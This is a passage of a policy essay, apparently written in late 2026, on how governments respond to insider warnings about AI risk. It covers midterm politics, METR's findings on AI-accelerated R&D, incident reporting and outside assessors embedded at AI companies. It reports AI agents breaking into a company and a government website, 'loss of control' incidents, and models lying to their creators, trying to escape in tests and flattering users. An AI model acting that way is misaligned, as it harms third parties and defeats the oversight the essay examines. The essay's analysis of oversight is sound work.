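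Since 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated content. According to the CNN report, China has resisted rules strict enough to deal with the loss of control that American researchers fear. American politicians often argue that regulation would let China take the lead in AI, and Trump has said that President Xi Jinping announced China would do nothing to hinder AI. The labelling rule shows that Chinese regulators are willing to impose some burdens on AI companies, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a warning like Hubinger's.

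Some American states have moved faster than any of these governments on the specific danger he described. In the autumn of 2026, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, ordered a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks that explicitly covers AI systems building their own successors. Virginia has no regulator for frontier AI, so its officials will ask companies for the confidential reports they already give to regulators in New York and the EU, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). This is an inexpensive way around the state's lack of authority, if the companies agree. The plan aims to prevent attacks and harden infrastructure against them. That might limit the damage such systems could do in Virginia, but it would not stop a company from building them.

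### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't show how many people were voting about extinction and how many about electricity bills. Another exit poll found that large majorities did not want a data center in their community, and voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict them. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness, and this election does not show that they have started to.

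The result still changed who decides what Congress discusses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The roundup also reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

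None of the federal bills in the table had become law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was revising it to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. These changes come closer than any other federal proposal to specifically addressing what Coxon and Hubinger had warned about. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

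A bill with only Democratic support would pass the new House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. If it passed there, it would go to a president who has called the danger a hoax. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

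## Whether the historical record applies to AI

The AI record is short, and supporters of all three views can cite it. Those who believe that regulators wait for harm can point out that insiders had warned Congress since 2024, that it had still passed no law by December 2026, and that senators who wanted one cited recent hacking. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, takes this view of AI and distinguishes failures to detect risks from failures to act on them. In 1988 a student accidentally released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. This was a failure of detection, because no agency had been watching for such a program. Gene editing was a failure of action. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too soon to edit human embryos and bring them to birth, but China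 made this a crime only after a Chinese scientist had done it in 2018. Washington's response to AI looks more like a failure of action, because its politicians have heard the warnings.

One argument for discounting most warnings is that the most frightening ones concern systems that do not exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. On this view, Congress declined to pass expensive laws on weak evidence.

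The conditional view explains the record most neatly. No federal agency has the job of inspecting AI developers, so nobody inspected them. The Trump administration had export controls, and it used them in June, before the summer's incidents. But a lack of authority excuses only the agencies. Congress could have created that authority, as it could have for leaded petrol, and the conditional view explains much less about why legislatures wait.

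### Where AI differs from a cargo door

An inspector could have tested Dan Applegate's warning about a cargo door by pushing on its handle. Some AI warnings can also be tested, including William Saunders's claim that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models. But the warnings about the largest harms concern superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so they can't be tested this way. The closest older case is probably the ozone layer, since Molina and Rowland also described a harm that nobody had observed. But they could rely on well-understood chemistry, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

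Even current models are hard to diagnose. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence, compares AI companies with NASA after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model flatters its users, the company usually retrains it until it does so less often, without learning exactly what caused the flattery. Researchers do now study models' internal workings, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference, but AI insiders will seldom be able to tell an official which part of a model is faulty.

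Another difference is that several AI executives share their employees' fears, whereas executives who sold leaded petrol defended it. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei after he called for a slowdown in September, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. The executives' agreement with insiders deserves some weight because their companies can no longer give the usual reply that their own experts see no problem.

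A warning from the head of an AI company invites suspicion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Warning that a product could become powerful enough to end humanity also signals to investors that it is powerful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has an interest too, because a slowdown could reduce sales of chips. These motives don't show whether the warning is true, but they are a good reason to prefer claims that someone outside the company has checked.

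Rivalry between states matters more for AI than for most of the older hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration could have made American DC-10s safer whatever other countries did. But if one country stops its companies from building superintelligence and another does not, much of the danger remains. Suppose officials think the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. By the earlier decision rule, a measure that would remove all of the danger is worthwhile if the potential loss is more than 10 times the measure's cost. If acting alone would remove only 30 percent of the danger, the potential loss has to be more than 33 times the cost, before counting any advantage the country gives up.

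The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives the example of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected its conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. Rivalry is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but a weak one against rules that barely slow anyone down, such as a duty to report near misses.

Finally, the worst AI disaster would leave nobody alive to investigate it. The National Transportation Safety Board learned how the DC-10's door failed partly because the first aircraft to lose one landed safely. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system, and they may draw the wrong lesson from it.

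That forecast about how AI will develop could be wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company but too clumsy to avoid getting caught, which is some reason to expect more intermediate cases. But if the argument is even partly right, it undermines the second view, because officials can defend discounting most warnings when an occasional miss is tolerable, and it would not be in this case.

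### How far the experts disagree

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is one researcher's judgment, and nobody can test it yet. Experts have also made forecasts on the narrower question of how much AI speeds up work on AI and software. Of the forecasts that have been tested, some were too high and others too low.

In a METR trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a random selection of them. Economists had predicted that the tools would shorten the work by 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Instead, the tools made the work take 19 percent longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed they had worked faster.

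In 2026, some AI experts underestimated how much AI development would speed up, although an official might have concluded that such experts exaggerate. That November, METR reported on eleven weeks of research into Anthropic. Its main estimate, according to the Indian Express, was that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

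The 2025 trial and the 2026 report measured different things, so the report does not overturn the trial. The trial is also a reason to distrust one of the report's more striking figures. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but people in the trial were wrong even about whether the tools had helped.

People who have seen the same confidential data still disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain. Predictions vary accordingly. OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, while thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away.

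Officials can reasonably refuse to adopt any one of these estimates, but the disagreement among them is no reason for reassurance. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent will disagree about a ban, but both should want a cheap inspection.

### How the warnings have fared

In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because people might use it to produce misleading news and spam in bulk. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning proved to be a false alarm for GPT-2, but the general worry was better founded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists later harms, including election disinformation and a $25.6 million scam carried out with AI's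 help.

Other warnings are hard to assess even in hindsight. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude 4 Opus because its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. If no attack followed, that could be because the safeguards worked or because the danger was small. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had promised in 2023 to define its next, higher level of risk before reaching this one, and had since dropped the full promise. Anthropic, which both gave the warning and decided what it was obliged to do in response, replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

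Warnings about how models behave have proved more accurate. *If Anyone Builds It* describes people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, as some people had predicted, but the general reaction was closer to indifference.

OpenAI employees reportedly complained about weak oversight of testing. If they did so before the July break-in, their complaints now look well founded. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has admitted several incidents.

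The warning that AI would speed up its own development falls between the near-term and long-range claims. METR's report largely confirms that the acceleration has begun, though humans still direct the work at Anthropic. It does not confirm that AI will improve itself without people, or that people would lose control if it did.

Events have not yet tested the warnings of extinction. Suppose someone had forecast in 2024 a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, with the risk spread evenly over that time. The chance of getting through the first two years safely would have been 0.9^(2/10), or about 98 percent. Two quiet years are therefore almost no evidence against such a forecast, and even less if the danger lies mostly in later systems.

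Insiders' success with near-term warnings lends only some credibility to their long-range ones. An engineer who says that nobody is watching the test agents has seen this firsthand, but neither that engineer nor anyone else has inside knowledge of superintelligence.

### Whether smaller incidents prompt action

Many people expect governments to act on the larger danger once a smaller incident makes it vivid. History offers limited support. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) catalogues a dozen kinds of event that people used to argue for new policies on other technologies. The size of the harm was a poor guide to the response:

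- Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun.
- The pandemic that began in 2019 killed millions. Suspicion that it had started in a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research, but no significant policy change.
- Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but it fed the opposition that brought about a de facto European moratorium on them.

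AI Impacts' list of events shows that an incident can produce a strong response to the wrong danger. But it can't be used to estimate how often an incident leads to new rules, because AI Impacts chose events that people had used in campaigns and did not study all of them closely.

The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, identified five conditions under which such events had led to international agreements: an existing institution with expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and solutions ready to use. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout across Europe made the cause and the shared danger obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months. The 2011 Fukushima accident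 received the same maximum severity rating but produced only a non-binding plan.

The ozone hole also fits. By the time scientists reported it in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for CFCs. But four main cases are very few for testing five conditions, and The Option Space calls the result a rough map rather than a predictive model.

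By these conditions, the AI incidents of 2026 were unlikely to produce a treaty. OpenAI made the cause clear by taking responsibility, and some of the harm crossed borders. ITPro reports that the company's agents also hacked an Australian government website. But no international body had a role like the atomic energy agency's, and the great powers saw each other as competitors. The employees who signed the July letter were still asking for someone to develop the tools for a slowdown.

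A national government needs fewer of these conditions. Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the damage stayed in Pennsylvania, but American regulators improved operator training, and the industry set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. This is a fairly good example of an incident prompting action before a larger disaster, whereas the DC-10's near miss over Windsor did not prompt enough action to prevent one.

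Even a good response can come too late. Nearly 21 months passed between the Windsor accident and the crash near Paris, and 18 between the incident at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Aircraft and reactors changed very little in that time. If METR's estimate is right, frontier models now improve about as much in one year as they used to in two, so a legislature that takes 18 months to respond to an incident may regulate systems that companies have already replaced.

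The response may also address only the incident that prompted it. The federal bills on shutdown and testing that followed the break-in are sensible measures against escaping agents, but they do not directly address AI that builds its successors.

### Reporting near misses

Officials would not have to wait for a famous incident if companies reported smaller ones. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. They examined nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, to see which designs might suit AI.

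Their main finding is that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment. An engineer who expects a report to bring a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Agencies can have a similar problem, because receiving many reports may make them look as if they have failed. Wei and Heim regard NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting, partly because NASA is not a regulator. This suggests that AI needs at least two channels, one for compulsory reports of serious incidents to a regulator and one for confidential reports of near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone.

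Such a system would make some insider warnings much easier to check. An official who hears that test agents keep escaping could look up how often this has happened and at which companies. California's law will help only partly, since it may not cover near misses. The reports could not confirm a warning about superintelligence, but a steady rise in escapes or deception would be relevant evidence.

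### Assessors inside the companies

A report covers only what someone noticed and chose to disclose. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond reporting and agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

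OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two groups at OpenAI. It draws on NDTV's report, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

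| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Free discussion only with staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
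| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

All three groups may say publicly how redactions affected their work, which is a safeguard because readers will at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, as Transluce itself says. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for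 this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The most important restriction for insider warnings is on conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved brings a concern to Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing it in substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who fears retaliation would therefore be unwise to count on Apollo to keep a warning confidential.

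The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is nearly as serious. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about models already on sale. METR linked the recent acceleration at Anthropic to models the company had not released, and insiders expect the worst dangers to appear in unreleased models first.

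With inside access, METR found in its November report that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. It also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached either conclusion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

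That is a reasonable argument against telling the whole world, but not against telling a regulator. (McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the new programme, so it is not a test of the October terms.)

Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the July break-in had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

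Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR is closer to the National Transportation Safety Board in 1972, which understood the problem with the DC-10's door but could only recommend a repair. Unlike METR, however, the board had a regulator to which it could send its recommendation.
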